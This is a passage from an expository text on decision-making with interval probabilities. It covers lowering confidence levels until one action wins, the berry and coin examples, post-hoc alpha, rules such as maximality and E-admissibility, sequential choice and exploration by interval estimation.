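In the general version, the agent has a series of bodies of knowledge. Each is the set of statements that the agent accepts if it tolerates a certain risk of error, α, and each leaves open its own credal set of probability distributions. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the body of knowledge that has the lowest risk of error.
2. Use it to compute an expected-utility interval for each action, and discard every action that another one beats.
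3. If one action is left, choose it.
4. If several are left, move to the body of knowledge with the next lowest risk and repeat.
5. If the risk becomes too high for the decision at hand, stop without a verdict.

The search also ends if the credal set shrinks to a single distribution, because the agent can then compare ordinary expected utilities.

Lowering the confidence level is the simplest version. One example is the two programs left undominated earlier, A with ten successes in ten tries and B with six.

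| Confidence level | A's lower end | B's upper end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.87 | none |
| 95% | 0.72 | 0.83 | none |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.81 | none |
| 85% | 0.83 | 0.79 | A |

These are Wilson intervals, and the exact level at which they separate is about 89%.

### A limit set by the stakes

Loui and colleagues say that the tolerable risk of error depends on the odds. For a lottery that pays 20 to 1, they say, it is pointless to use a body of knowledge with a 5% risk of error or more. If no body of knowledge with a lower risk singles out one action, the method doesn't tell the agent which to choose.

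The reason is that the agent treats what it accepts as certain. Suppose it accepts a statement that has a 5% chance of being false. It would then gladly stake $20 to win $1 on that statement, but the bet loses money on average:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05.

If it stakes only $10 to win $1, it gains 45 cents on average, so treating the statement as certain leads to the same choice as using its probability.

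Kyburg (2013) writes in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that if the ratio of costs to benefits always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 has the same effect on decisions as certainty.

The limit also applies to probabilities that the agent derives from an interval. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Kyburg, 2013) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a coin lands heads between 48% and 52% of the time. Kyburg advises this person not to bet at 1,000 to 1 against twelve heads in twelve tosses. If the interval is right, the chance of twelve heads is at most about 1 in 2,600, which would be low enough to justify the bet. But the 1% chance that the interval is wrong is ten times the probability at which the bet breaks even, so the interval cannot justify those odds.

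### The berry example

Loui and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an agent that finds a berry and must decide whether to eat it. A good berry is worth 10 and a bad one −30. If the agent leaves the berry, the result is −10 if it gets hungry later and 0 if it does not. With g for the probability that the berry is good and h for the probability of getting hungry, the expected utilities are

- eating: 40g − 30
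- not eating: −10h.

The agent has eaten four such berries, and all four were good. On 14 trips without eating, it got hungry three times. Loui and colleagues say they use Clopper–Pearson intervals, and they find that neither action wins at 99% confidence but eating wins at 75%. However, their printed intervals are not the Clopper–Pearson intervals for these data.

| Level | g | h | Eating | Not eating | Verdict |
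|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, printed | 0.35 to 1 | 0 to 0.55 | −16.8 to 10 | −5.5 to 0 | none |
| 99%, recomputed | 0.27 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.59 | −19.4 to 10 | −5.9 to −0.3 | none |
| 75%, printed | 0.75 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0 to 10 | −3 to −1.5 | eat |
| 75%, recomputed | 0.59 to 1 | 0.09 to 0.40 | −6.2 to 10 | −4.0 to −0.9 | none |
| 45%, recomputed | 0.72 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.33 | −1.0 to 10 | −3.3 to −1.3 | eat |

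The printed −16.8 is a separate slip, since a g of 0.35 gives −16.

With the recomputed intervals, eating wins only when the confidence level falls to about 47%, which gives each interval a 53% risk of error. Perhaps Loui and colleagues meant 75% for each end of the interval separately, leaving out 25% on each side. That is close, but eating wins only when each side leaves out almost 27%.

The stakes rule out a 53% risk of error. A bad berry does three times as much harm as a good one does good, so by Kyburg's calculation the risk must stay below 25%. Even a more generous conversion of the odds, to one in three, would not allow that. The example therefore does not settle which action to choose, and the agent still needs a fallback rule. To justify eating on statistical grounds with the same record of hunger, the agent would need seven good berries out of seven at 75% confidence, or thirteen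 out of thirteen at 95%.

The procedure works much more convincingly in a second version of the example, because the agent gains a great deal of information by accepting one nearly certain statement. Suppose that between 30% and 80% of all berries are good, but between 84% and 88% of soft ones are, and that the agent is 99.9% sure this berry is soft. Until it accepts that the berry is soft, it uses the wider interval, and eating has an expected utility between −18 and 2. Once it accepts the statement, eating has an expected utility of at least 3.6. Not eating has an expected utility of at most 0, so eating wins. Accepting the statement adds only 0.1% to the risk of error, which is well within the limit.

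### Why lower the level at all?

An agent could suspend judgement when the intervals overlap. The psychologist Lola Lopes, replying to Kyburg, objected that this is no easier to defend than suspending judgement whenever the possible outcomes overlap. Eating the berry can yield anything from −30 to 10 and leaving it anything from −10 to 0, but nobody would refuse to choose for that reason alone.

Loui and colleagues accept that the objection has merit, because the width of an interval is partly arbitrary. Only the interval from 0 to 1 carries no risk of error, and it is useless for most decisions. An agent that uses a 95% interval has already given up some certainty to get a useful answer. If the 95% intervals don't settle the choice and a 94% level would also be acceptable, the agent has no reason to stop at 95%. It should use the highest confidence level that produces a decision.

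This is a good reply to someone who treats 95% as special. But Loui and colleagues recognise that it fails if the agent has an independent reason to use a particular level. Hill (2013) proposes such a reason in *Confidence and decision*: the higher the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before the agent may rely on it. An agent might use 90% intervals when little is at stake and 99% intervals when a lot is.

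In Hill's example, a regional governor approves a factory because experts put the chance that its fumes will reach nearby farms at no more than 1 in 100,000. The governor then considers a plan to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The experts give the same probability that pollen will reach other crops, but the possible gains and losses are a thousand times larger. The governor can reasonably rely on the estimate for the factory yet decline to rely on it for the maize. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) applies the approach to climate policy, where scientists attach different degrees of confidence to different estimates of warming.

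Hill's agent sets its confidence level according to the stakes, whether or not one action wins at that level. Loui's agent uses the stakes only to limit the level, then searches within that limit for a level at which one action wins. Both agents tolerate less error when more is at stake, but a betting test by Loui (2013), in *Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed*, used the lower confidence level for larger lotteries.

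Another argument for the procedure is that the agent accepts the extra risk only for the decision at hand. It keeps the whole series of credal sets and starts again from the safest one for the next decision. Loui and colleagues reject, for computer systems, the behaviourist view that choices reveal beliefs. On that view, an agent that eats the berry must now hold only the probabilities that favour eating, so it would change its estimate of berries without having seen a new one. They argue that the system's estimates should come from samples and experts, not from the decisions it happens to face.

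### Choosing the level after seeing the data

A confidence level guarantees coverage only if the user chooses it independently of the data. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, describe an analyst who computes a 99% interval for the risk of a vaccine, finds it too wide to guide policy, and tries 95% and then 90%. The final interval no longer has its stated coverage. Statisticians call this the problem of roving alphas. Loui's procedure has the same problem by design, because it tells the user to lower the level until one action wins.

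Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, works through a simple case. An analyst claims significance at the 1% level if the p-value is 0.01 or less, and otherwise tests at the 5% level. Suppose the hypothesis under test is true. Every claim at the 1% level is then wrong, because the analyst uses that level only when the test rejects the hypothesis. When the analyst uses the 5% level, the error rate is about 4%. Dividing each actual error rate by the stated one and averaging over how often each level occurs gives

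0.01 × (1/0.01) + 0.99 × (0.0404/0.05) = 1.8,

where a sound method would give at most 1.

Loui's agent still has some guarantee, because Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals at lower levels always lie inside those at higher levels. If New beats Old at 99%, it also beats Old at every lower level. Whether or not there is a winner, the search therefore gives the same result as comparing the intervals once at the lowest permitted level, so a designer could do that instead.

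For two actions, the risk of a wrong verdict is therefore at most the largest error the designer permits, if the designer sets this limit before seeing the results. The confidence level at which the search stops does not give the procedure's error rate, so a robot that stops at 99% should not report a 1% risk if it would have continued down to 75%.

The next table gives the risk for two almost equally good programs with large samples of equal size.

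| Largest error permitted | Observed difference needed, in standard errors of the difference | Chance of naming the worse program |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.64 | 0.01% |
| 5% | 2.77 | 0.28% |
| 25% | 1.63 | 5.2% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 17% |
| no limit | any | 50% |

In the last row, the Wilson intervals can shrink to the observed success rates. The robot then chooses the program with the higher observed rate, which is the policy that interval dominance was meant to improve on.

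This can bring back the problem of the single unlucky trial. Suppose New fails on its first try. Its Wilson interval falls below Old's once the confidence level drops to about 67%. A failed coupling loses about as much as a successful one gains, so any confidence level above 50% would be acceptable, and the robot would drop New after one failure. Clopper–Pearson intervals are more conservative and do not separate at any level after one failure. After two, they separate at about 48%, just below the 50% limit.

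But after one success in two tries, neither action wins however far the robot lowers the confidence level. New's observed rate is one half, like Old's, so their intervals overlap at every level. They also overlap at every level before New's first try, when the robot has no data on it. In both cases the robot needs another rule, such as the programmer's advice.

Statisticians have developed intervals that let the user choose the confidence level after seeing the data. In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025), Chugg and colleagues explain that the guarantee for these intervals limits an expected loss instead of a probability of error. They give each interval a score of 0 if it contains the true value and 1/α if it misses, and require an average score of at most 1. A 95% interval chosen in advance meets this requirement because it scores 20 in 5% of cases, for an average of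 1. They also simulated an analyst who always picks the smallest α at which the interval misses the true value. Ordinary intervals averaged 7.1, while the two narrower kinds of post-hoc interval averaged about 0.5 and 0.4.

These post-hoc intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In large samples, one of them, tuned in advance for the 95% level, extends 2.72 standard errors to either side of the estimate at 95% and 2.12 at 75%, compared with 1.96 and 1.15 for an ordinary interval. Since the post-hoc 75% interval is wider than an ordinary 95% interval, an agent that wants to lower its level freely would often do better to keep to ordinary intervals at a fixed 95% level.

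### Intervals that do not nest

The search affects the agent's choices only if a less cautious interval sometimes extends outside the more cautious one. This can happen when the agent accepts a new statement instead of lowering a confidence level.

In another example from Loui and colleagues, the agent has just eaten, so it will not get hungry, and it finds a berry that looks good. The probability that the berry is good is between 0.6 and 0.8. Eating it has an expected utility between −6 and 2, while not eating it gives 0, so neither action wins. When the agent tolerates a higher risk of error, it also accepts that the lighting is misleading. The probability that the berry is good falls to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the agent leaves it.

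Now someone offers the agent an even-money bet that the same berry is good. The agent starts again with the safest body of knowledge, where the probability is at least 0.6, so it takes the bet without considering the misleading light. An agent that had settled on the narrower interval would decline.

Leaving the berry and taking the bet may look contradictory, but a single probability of 0.65 would justify both, since eating pays only above 0.75 and the bet pays above 0.5. Other cases are worse. Suppose the safest body of knowledge puts the chance that a berry is either sweet or sour at exactly 40%, and the chance of each between 10% and 30%. A less cautious one puts each at 5%. Someone offers the agent three deals, one at a time, on tickets that each pay a dollar:

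- It can sell a ticket on "sweet" for 15 cents. The safest body of knowledge is indecisive, and the next one favours selling.
- It can sell a ticket on "sour" for 15 cents, and sells for the same reason.
- It can buy a ticket on "sweet or sour" for 35 cents. The safest body of knowledge already favours buying.

The agent receives 30 cents for the two tickets it sold and pays 35 for the one it bought. Whatever the berry turns out to be, the ticket it bought pays exactly what the agent owes on the other two, so the agent is certain to lose 5 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many regard vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

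Loui and colleagues answer that the agent's odds are consistent whenever it considers several lotteries together. If it faced all three deals at once, it would use one body of knowledge for all of them. It would then sell the first two tickets and decline the third, which avoids the certain loss. The problem arises only when someone collects odds that the agent gave separately.

The answer protects an agent that can see its related decisions in advance. A robot that makes its decisions one at a time would have to remember its earlier bets and include them in each new decision. Kyburg holds that the Dutch book argument requires only that some ordinary probability distribution be compatible with the agent's uncertainties. Each body of knowledge in the example meets this condition by itself, but no distribution is compatible with both.

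If the credal sets are nested, the agent's choices cannot add up to a guaranteed loss. An action that wins in a wide set also has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the narrower sets inside it, so all the agent's choices are favourable under any distribution in the narrowest set. Lowering the confidence level is therefore safe in this respect with Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals, which nest, but not with Blyth and Still's exact intervals, which do not always nest.

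## Comparison with decision rules for imprecise probabilities

An agent can keep the same intervals and change the decision rule instead of lowering the confidence level to narrow them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for agents that know probabilities only within limits, and some of these rules select an action even when the intervals overlap widely.

### Six rules

All six rules below start from the agent's credal set. If the agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, the set contains one distribution for each probability in that range. E_p[A] is action A's expected utility under the distribution p, and L(A) and U(A) are its lowest and highest values over the credal set. For Old and New, L and U are the ends of the success-probability intervals, as before.

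- Interval dominance rejects A if some rival B has L(B) > U(A).
- Maximality rejects A if one rival has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set.
- E-admissibility keeps A if A is best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution in the credal set.
- Γ-maximin chooses the action with the highest L(A).
- Γ-maximax chooses the action with the highest U(A).
- The Hurwicz rule chooses the action with the highest value of ηL(A) + (1 − η)U(A), where η is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the agent's caution.

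Γ denotes the credal set. The first three rules may keep several actions, while the last three select only one unless there is a tie. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, call the two groups "indecision-prone" and "indecision-resistant". The Hurwicz rule reduces to Γ-maximin when η = 1 and to Γ-maximax when η = 0. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, favour intermediate values of η because they consider pure Γ-maximin overpessimistic.

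### Six bets on a coin

Troffaes compares the first five rules on six bets on the coin described above. Each bet's expected utility is linear in the probability of heads, so the ends of its interval are the expected utilities when that probability is 0.28 and 0.70.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected-utility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
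| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Interval dominance rejects only option 4, whose upper end of 2.30 is below option 5's lower end of 2.35. It keeps {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}.

Maximality also rejects option 6, even though its interval overlaps almost completely with that of option 1. If h is the probability of heads, option 1 is better than option 6 by 0.3 − 0.4h, which is at least 0.02 over the whole range of h. Maximality therefore keeps {1, 2, 3, 5}.

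E-admissibility is stricter and rejects option 5, leaving {1, 2, 3}. Option 2 is best when h is below 0.4, option 3 when h is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when h is above 2/3. Option 5 is never best, although no single rival beats it throughout the range.

Γ-maximin chooses option 5, which has the highest lower end, and Γ-maximax chooses option 2, which has the highest upper end. The Hurwicz rule chooses option 2 if η is below 1/7, option 3 if η is between 1/7 and 5/6, and option 5 if η is above 5/6. Moderately cautious agents therefore choose option 3, which neither Γ-maximin nor Γ-maximax selects.

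### How the rules nest

The pattern in the example is general. For any set of options,

Γ-maximax ⊆ E-admissible ⊆ maximal ⊆ undominated,

Γ-maximin ⊆ maximal,

where each name stands for the set of options that the rule selects. Troffaes proves each step for credal sets that include their boundaries, so that some distribution in the set actually produces each end of an interval.

1. Suppose A has the highest upper end, and take the distribution that produces it. No rival can do better under that distribution, since no rival has a higher upper end. A is therefore E-admissible.
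2. If A is best under some distribution, no rival is better under every distribution. A is therefore maximal.
3. Suppose B beats A by interval dominance. Then E_p[B] ≥ L(B) > U(A) ≥ E_p[A] for every p, so B is better under every distribution. Maximality therefore rejects everything that interval dominance rejects.
4. Suppose A has the highest lower end, and some B were better under every distribution. B would then also be better under the distribution that produces B's own lower end, so L(B) would be above L(A), which is a contradiction. A is therefore maximal.

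The fourth argument also works for the Hurwicz rule, because a rival that is better under every distribution has an interval with higher lower and upper ends. The three rules that select a single action therefore never choose one that interval dominance has discarded, so each can serve as a fallback rule when intervals overlap. Martin and Allen's printed advice rule can mistakenly choose a discarded action when there is a third program.

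### What the rules choose for Old and New

After 500 successes in 1,000 tries, Old's interval is 0.469 to 0.531. After one success in two tries, New's is 0.013 to 0.987. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all keep both programs. Γ-maximin chooses Old because its lower bound, 0.469, is above New's, 0.013. Γ-maximax chooses New because its upper bound, 0.987, is above Old's, 0.531. Martin and Allen print New's interval as 0.025 to 0.975, which leads to the same choices.

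The Hurwicz rule with η = ½ compares the midpoints, which are both exactly 0.5. Any η above ½ selects Old and any η below ½ selects New, so the designer's choice of η, not the data, determines which program is selected. A Bayesian who starts by treating all success probabilities as equally plausible also arrives at 0.5 for both programs.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, a 2026 paper on decisions that the data cannot settle, calls the choice among undominated actions the "fundamentally hard part" of decision-making under uncertainty. Besides maximin and expected welfare, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) considers minimax regret, which chooses the action with the smallest possible shortfall from the best one. If the robot runs Old, its largest possible regret is 0.987 − 0.469 = 0.518. If it runs New, the figure is 0.531 −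 0.013, which is also 0.518. This is no coincidence. For two actions whose success probabilities can vary freely within their intervals, Old has the smaller maximum regret when

U(New) − L(Old) < U(Old) − L(New),

and moving the terms around turns this into a comparison of midpoints.

The rules also lead to different behaviour when a robot learns from its own tries. Before New's first run, its interval is 0 to 1. Under Γ-maximin, the robot chooses Old, so it never runs New and New's lower end stays at 0. Comparing midpoints gives a tie. If the robot breaks the tie in New's favour and the run fails, New's exact interval becomes 0 to 0.975 and its midpoint falls to 0.4875, so the robot drops New after one failure. Under Γ-maximax, the robot keeps running New for longer, and repeatedly choosing the action with the highest upper end is a standard way to learn while acting.

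Γ-maximin is less rigid if someone else supplies the evidence. Suppose the programmer has run New 100 times on a test track. Γ-maximin adopts New if at least 57 of those runs succeeded, because the lower end of New's Wilson interval is then above 0.469. Interval dominance adopts New only if at least 63 succeeded.

### When the differences vanish

The three rules that can keep several actions (interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility) give the same result for Old and New because the robot knows each program only from its own trials, and nothing it has learned about one limits the other's success probability. The three rules always keep the same actions when each action's success probability can take any value in its own interval, whatever the others are.

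To prove this, take an undominated action A. The upper end of its interval is at least as high as every rival's lower end. Since the values can vary independently, A's success probability could be at its upper end while every rival's is at its lower end. A would then be best, or tied for best, so it is E-admissible. The inclusions above give the converse. *Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty* uses the same argument to show that an option is "possibly optimal" exactly when its upper end is at least as high as every rival's lower end.

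In the earlier example of three programs with ten tries each, the intervals were 0.72 to 1.00, 0.31 to 0.83 and 0.11 to 0.60. The second program could be the best, for example if its success probability is 0.8 and the first program's is 0.75. The third cannot be the best, because its interval lies entirely below the first program's. A more sophisticated rule than interval dominance would still leave the designer with the first two.

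The rules give different results when the same unknown affects several actions, as in the earlier example of the dry or greasy couplers. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5w and B with probability 0.2 + 0.5w, where the agent knows only that w is between 0 and 1. The intervals, 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7, overlap, but A's probability is 0.1 higher whatever w is. Maximality and E-admissibility reject B, and Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and the Hurwicz rule all choose A. Only interval dominance rejects neither action. Kikuti and colleagues illustrate the same fault with two actions whose expected utilities rise together, and conclude that interval dominance does not capture true dominance.

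Interval dominance compares A's value at w = 0 with B's at w = 1, although w cannot have both values at once. Maximality, like Bewley's condition, compares the two actions under the same w, so the influence of w that they share cancels out.

This matters in fields where many uncertain quantities enter one model. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) deals with health economics, where analysts often don't know how a model's inputs depend on each other. It lists interval dominance, maximality and Γ-maximin as possible rules and says that the choice depends on the decision-maker's tolerance for ambiguity and conservatism. Those attitudes are a good reason to prefer Γ-maximin or Γ-maximax, but they don't explain why anyone would prefer interval dominance to maximality. In the case of A and B above, choosing A carries no risk of doing worse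 than B, so an agent that cannot choose between them is not being cautious.

### Confidence intervals in place of a credal set

The theory of credal sets assumes that the true distribution is in the set, but a confidence interval may not contain the true value. If the samples are independent, the probability that all the 95% intervals contain their true values is about 90% for two intervals and about 60% for ten. A designer who wants to treat the intervals as a credal set therefore needs a Bonferroni or similar correction.

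Combining separate intervals also makes the comparison depend on an implausible pair of success probabilities. On a graph with one program's probability on each axis, two intervals of equal width form a square. The corners are the least plausible part, because both estimates would have to be far off at once. Whether one program is judged better than the other depends on the corner where the program with the higher estimate is at the lower end of its interval and the other is at the upper end.

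With large samples of equal size, a round region can have the same joint coverage as the square, about 90%, without including the corners. Maximality over the round region finds a winner once the observed rates differ by 2.16 standard errors of the difference. Over the square, maximality and interval dominance both need 2.77. Part of the waste that Martin and Allen noticed therefore comes from the square shape, not from the use of sets. The direct test is even more sensitive, with a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, because it only has to limit errors about the difference. The round region raises the threshold for interval dominance to 3.05, because that rule uses only the region's widest extent along each axis.

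Another difference is that the designer chooses the confidence level, so the evidence alone does not determine the size of the set. Suppose New has succeeded in eight of ten tries. At the 95% level, the lower end of New's Wilson interval is 0.490 and Old's is 0.469, so Γ-maximin chooses New. At the 99% level, the same data give lower ends of 0.401 for New and 0.459 for Old, so it chooses Old.

Interval dominance favors neither program at either level. If the intervals are nested, raising the confidence level can make the rule stop favoring a program, but can never make it favor the other one. Troffaes points out more generally that interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility keep fewer options as the credal set shrinks, while Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax usually select one option even if the agent knows nothing. For a robot whose α is set by convention, this is a strong argument for using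 the first three rules to screen the options, even if another rule makes the final choice.

A confidence interval also assigns no probabilities to the values inside it, so the agent cannot average over them. Neither does a credal set, and one result is that E-admissibility treats an option that is best almost everywhere in the set like one that is best in only a small part of it. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose measuring the size of the part in which an option is best. In the coin example, option 3 is best over a range of heads probabilities 0.27 wide, option 2 over a range 0.12 wide and option 1 over a range only 0.03 wide. These widths are not probabilities, but they show that option 1 is best only if the coin is close to one extreme.

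*The E-measure* (2026) proposes a rule that uses the strength of the evidence and needs no credal set. For every possible level of outcome, the agent assesses the strength of the evidence against the claim that a decision does no better than that level. The rule excludes a decision if a rival has evidence at least as strong at every level and stronger at some. This avoids a fixed cut-off such as 95%, but it would probably not settle the choice between Old and New. The evidence against a success probability of 0.3 or less is far stronger for Old, but the evidence against 0.6 or less may be stronger for New. This is because Old's long record strongly suggests that its success probability is below 0.6, while New's record does not establish whether its own is above or below 0.6.

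### Randomised choices

Maximality compares options in pairs, while E-admissibility compares each option with all the others at once. This is why they disagree about option 5 in the coin example. Option 5 is at least as good as option 3 when the probability of heads is 0.35 or less, and at least as good as option 2 when it is 0.4125 or more. No probability meets both conditions, so E-admissibility rejects option 5, but maximality accepts it. Jansen and colleagues define an intermediate rule that accepts such an option if the distributions that support it are close enough to each other. The gap here is only 0.0625, so a fairly tolerant agent could keep option 5.

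Troffaes has an argument against keeping it. If the agent chooses option 2 with probability 1/5 and option 3 with probability 4/5, its expected gain is

- (1/5 × 0) + (4/5 × 3) = 2.4 if the coin lands heads, and
- (1/5 × 4) + (4/5 × 2) = 2.4 if it lands tails.

The mixture is worth 2.4 under every distribution, and option 5 is worth 2.35, so an agent that can randomise should never choose option 5. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution, because an E-admissible option is best under at least one distribution, and there it is at least as good as any average of its rivals. Once all mixtures are available, maximality and E-admissibility select the same options, a result that Jansen and colleagues attribute to Peter Walley, the main advocate of maximality.

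This agreement can fail if the credal set does not include its boundaries. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that pairwise comparison may then fail to identify the options that are best under some distribution, even when mixtures are available. E-admissibility identifies these options by definition.

The argument matters less if the agent cannot randomise. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, excludes mixtures unless the analyst lists them as options, because health authorities often cannot assign a treatment policy by lottery. A robot could easily randomise, but mixing Old and New would not improve its worst case. If the success probabilities vary independently, both can be at their lower ends together, so the lower end of the mixture is the weighted average of 0.469 and 0.013. Mixing improves the worst case only when one option does well in conditions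 where the other does badly, as with options 2 and 3.

### Computing cost

The usual practical argument for interval dominance is that it requires little computation. With ten options, it involves solving only 19 optimisation problems, whereas maximality may involve 90, one for every ordered pair of options.

Later work has weakened this argument. Utkin and Augustin test for E-admissibility by solving only one optimisation problem per option, which checks whether any distribution in the credal set makes that option at least as good as every rival. These problems are larger than those for interval dominance, but ten options require only ten of them. Kikuti and colleagues trace the underlying idea to earlier work by Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli, who did not discuss how much computation it requires.

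In *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019) at least halve the maximum number of pairwise comparisons needed for maximality. Their algorithm picks one distribution from the credal set and sorts the options by expected utility under it. An option can then lose only to options ranked above it, which leaves at most 45 comparisons for ten options. They also tested Troffaes's suggestion of first using interval dominance to remove weak options with little computation. This extra step sped up only one of the three algorithms they compared, and without it their new algorithm was the fastest in every scenario.

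The robot calculates each interval directly from a count of successes and tries. Because the success probabilities vary independently, the undominated programs are also the maximal and E-admissible ones. The amount of computation therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer any of these rules.

### Decisions in sequence

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's main objection to Γ-maximin concerns decisions made in stages. Kikuti and colleagues give a version of the example, which works as follows if the uncertain event is rain. The probability of rain is between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent can take a sure payment of 0.40 or make a bet that pays 1. One available bet wins if a fair coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry. If r is the probability of rain, the chance of winning is

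½r + ½(1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. Γ-maximin therefore prefers the bet to the sure payment.

Now suppose the agent sees the coin first. The bet becomes a bet on rain if the coin lands heads and on dry weather if it lands tails, and in either case the chance of winning could be as low as 0.25. Under Γ-maximin, the agent therefore switches to the sure 0.40 whichever way the coin lands, even though the coin reveals nothing about the weather.

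This can cost the agent money. Suppose it must pay 0.40 to choose before the toss but only 0.35 to choose afterwards. Choosing the bet before the toss leaves 0.10, while waiting and keeping to the same bet would leave 0.15. But the agent foresees that after the toss it will switch to the sure payment, which would leave only 0.05, so it pays the extra 0.05 to choose before seeing the result. An agent using Γ-maximax also makes later choices that conflict with its own best overall plan.

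Maximality and E-admissibility both keep the bets on rain and on dry weather after the toss, so they do not discard the good plan. But an agent that chooses afresh at each step may still fail to follow it. Under maximality, the agent could take the sure 0.40 after either result, since neither bet beats that payment under every distribution. Under E-admissibility, it could bet on rain after either result, and its overall chance of winning might then be as low as 0.25. To avoid this, the agent has to choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it.

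Comparing every whole plan quickly becomes impractical as plans get longer. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row allow at least 1,024 plans if none of them ends the plan early. Dynamic programming, or backward induction, starts from the last decisions, removes the bad choices there, and combines only the remaining ones with earlier steps. Huntley and Troffaes prove that with maximality and E-admissibility, this method always gives the same plans as comparing every whole plan, if every outcome has a positive probability under every distribution. The method may give different plans with interval dominance and Γ-maximin.

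In their counterexample for interval dominance, a fair coin decides which of two situations the agent faces. In the first, it can choose X, which is worth 1, or Y, which has an expected value between 2 and 3. In the second, it can only receive Z, which has an expected value between 1 and 3. Y and Z both depend on an event A with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Y yields 1.5 if A happens and 3.5 if not, while Z yields 0 if A happens and 4 if not.

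| | Expected-utility interval |
|---|---|
| X in the first situation | 1 |
| Y in the first situation | 2 to 3 |
| Whole plan with X | 1 to 2 |
| Whole plan with Y | 1.5 to 3 |

In the first situation, Y clearly beats X, so backward induction discards X. But the intervals for the two whole plans overlap between 1.5 and 2, so a comparison of whole plans keeps both. They overlap because each plan includes the same uncertain Z. This is the shared-unknown problem again, since the plan with Y is better by at least 0.5 under every distribution.

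Troffaes concludes that dynamic programming cannot be used with interval dominance, and prefers maximality and E-admissibility for sequential problems. This is correct if the aim is to find every undominated plan, but missing some of them does little harm to an agent that just wants a good plan. Huntley and Troffaes show that backward induction with interval dominance keeps every maximal plan, and that every plan it keeps is undominated. Backward induction therefore discards only plans that maximality would also reject, and does better than comparing whole plans by interval dominance. The failure is serious with Γ-maximin, because backward induction can end with a single plan that is worse than one it discarded.

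### What information is worth under each rule

An agent that cannot choose may be able to gather information first. Iskandar shows that the value of this information under a credal set depends on the decision rule the agent will then use. Under Γ-maximin, the value can be higher than any agent with a single distribution from the set would calculate.

Suppose the agent in Troffaes's coin example can learn how the coin will land before choosing. It would then take option 6 on heads, for 4.1, and option 2 on tails, for 4. If h is the probability of heads, its expected utility is 4 + 0.1h. Someone who knew h would value the information at this amount minus the expected utility of the best option without it. That value is lowest at h = 0.28, where it is 4.028 − 2.88 = 1.15, and highest at h = 0.4, where it is 4.04 − 2.40 = 1.64.

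A Γ-maximin agent compares worst cases, which are 4.028 with the information and 2.35 without it. It would therefore pay up to 1.68 for the information, more than any agent who knew the probability of heads would pay. The amount is high partly because the agent cannot hedge. If it could randomise, it could guarantee 2.40 without the information by mixing options 2 and 3, and would then pay at most 1.63.

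Maximality gives a range of prices for information instead of a single price. In an example by Huntley and Troffaes, a walker can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. With precise probabilities, the forecast is worth 1.2 units of utility. If the walker allows a 10% chance that these probabilities are completely wrong, then under maximality the walker should buy the newspaper below 0.58, should not buy it above 1.58, and may do either in between. A walker who buys it always follows the forecast, so the imprecision affects only whether to buy.

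The coin example also shows that discarding options early is risky. Maximality rejects option 6, which is always slightly worse than option 1 for an agent that has to choose now. But if the agent learns that the coin will land heads, option 6 becomes the best option. An agent that expects more information should therefore not discard rejected options until it makes its final choice.

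## Collecting more trials until the intervals separate

If a robot will couple many more cars, it can respond to overlapping intervals by running more trials, because what it learns can improve all its later choices. The longer an agent expects to go on choosing, the more it should explore, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of programs that learn by trial and error.

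Even one extra coupling can make the difference. Suppose the robot knows that Old succeeds 55% of the time and has never run New. If all success probabilities for New are equally plausible at the start, then after w successes in n tries the next try succeeds with probability (w + 1)/(n + 2). For the first try this is 0.5, so a robot with one coupling left should run Old. With two couplings left, running Old twice gives 1.10 successes on average. If the robot runs New first, it can keep New after a success, when the estimate rises to 2/3, and go back to Old after a failure. This gives

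0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108,

which is slightly better.

### Interval estimation

Leslie Kaelbling's interval estimation algorithm, published in 1993, makes this kind of exploration automatic. Before each run, the agent

1. computes a confidence interval for every action's success probability,
2. runs the action whose interval has the highest upper end, and
3. adds the result to that action's record.

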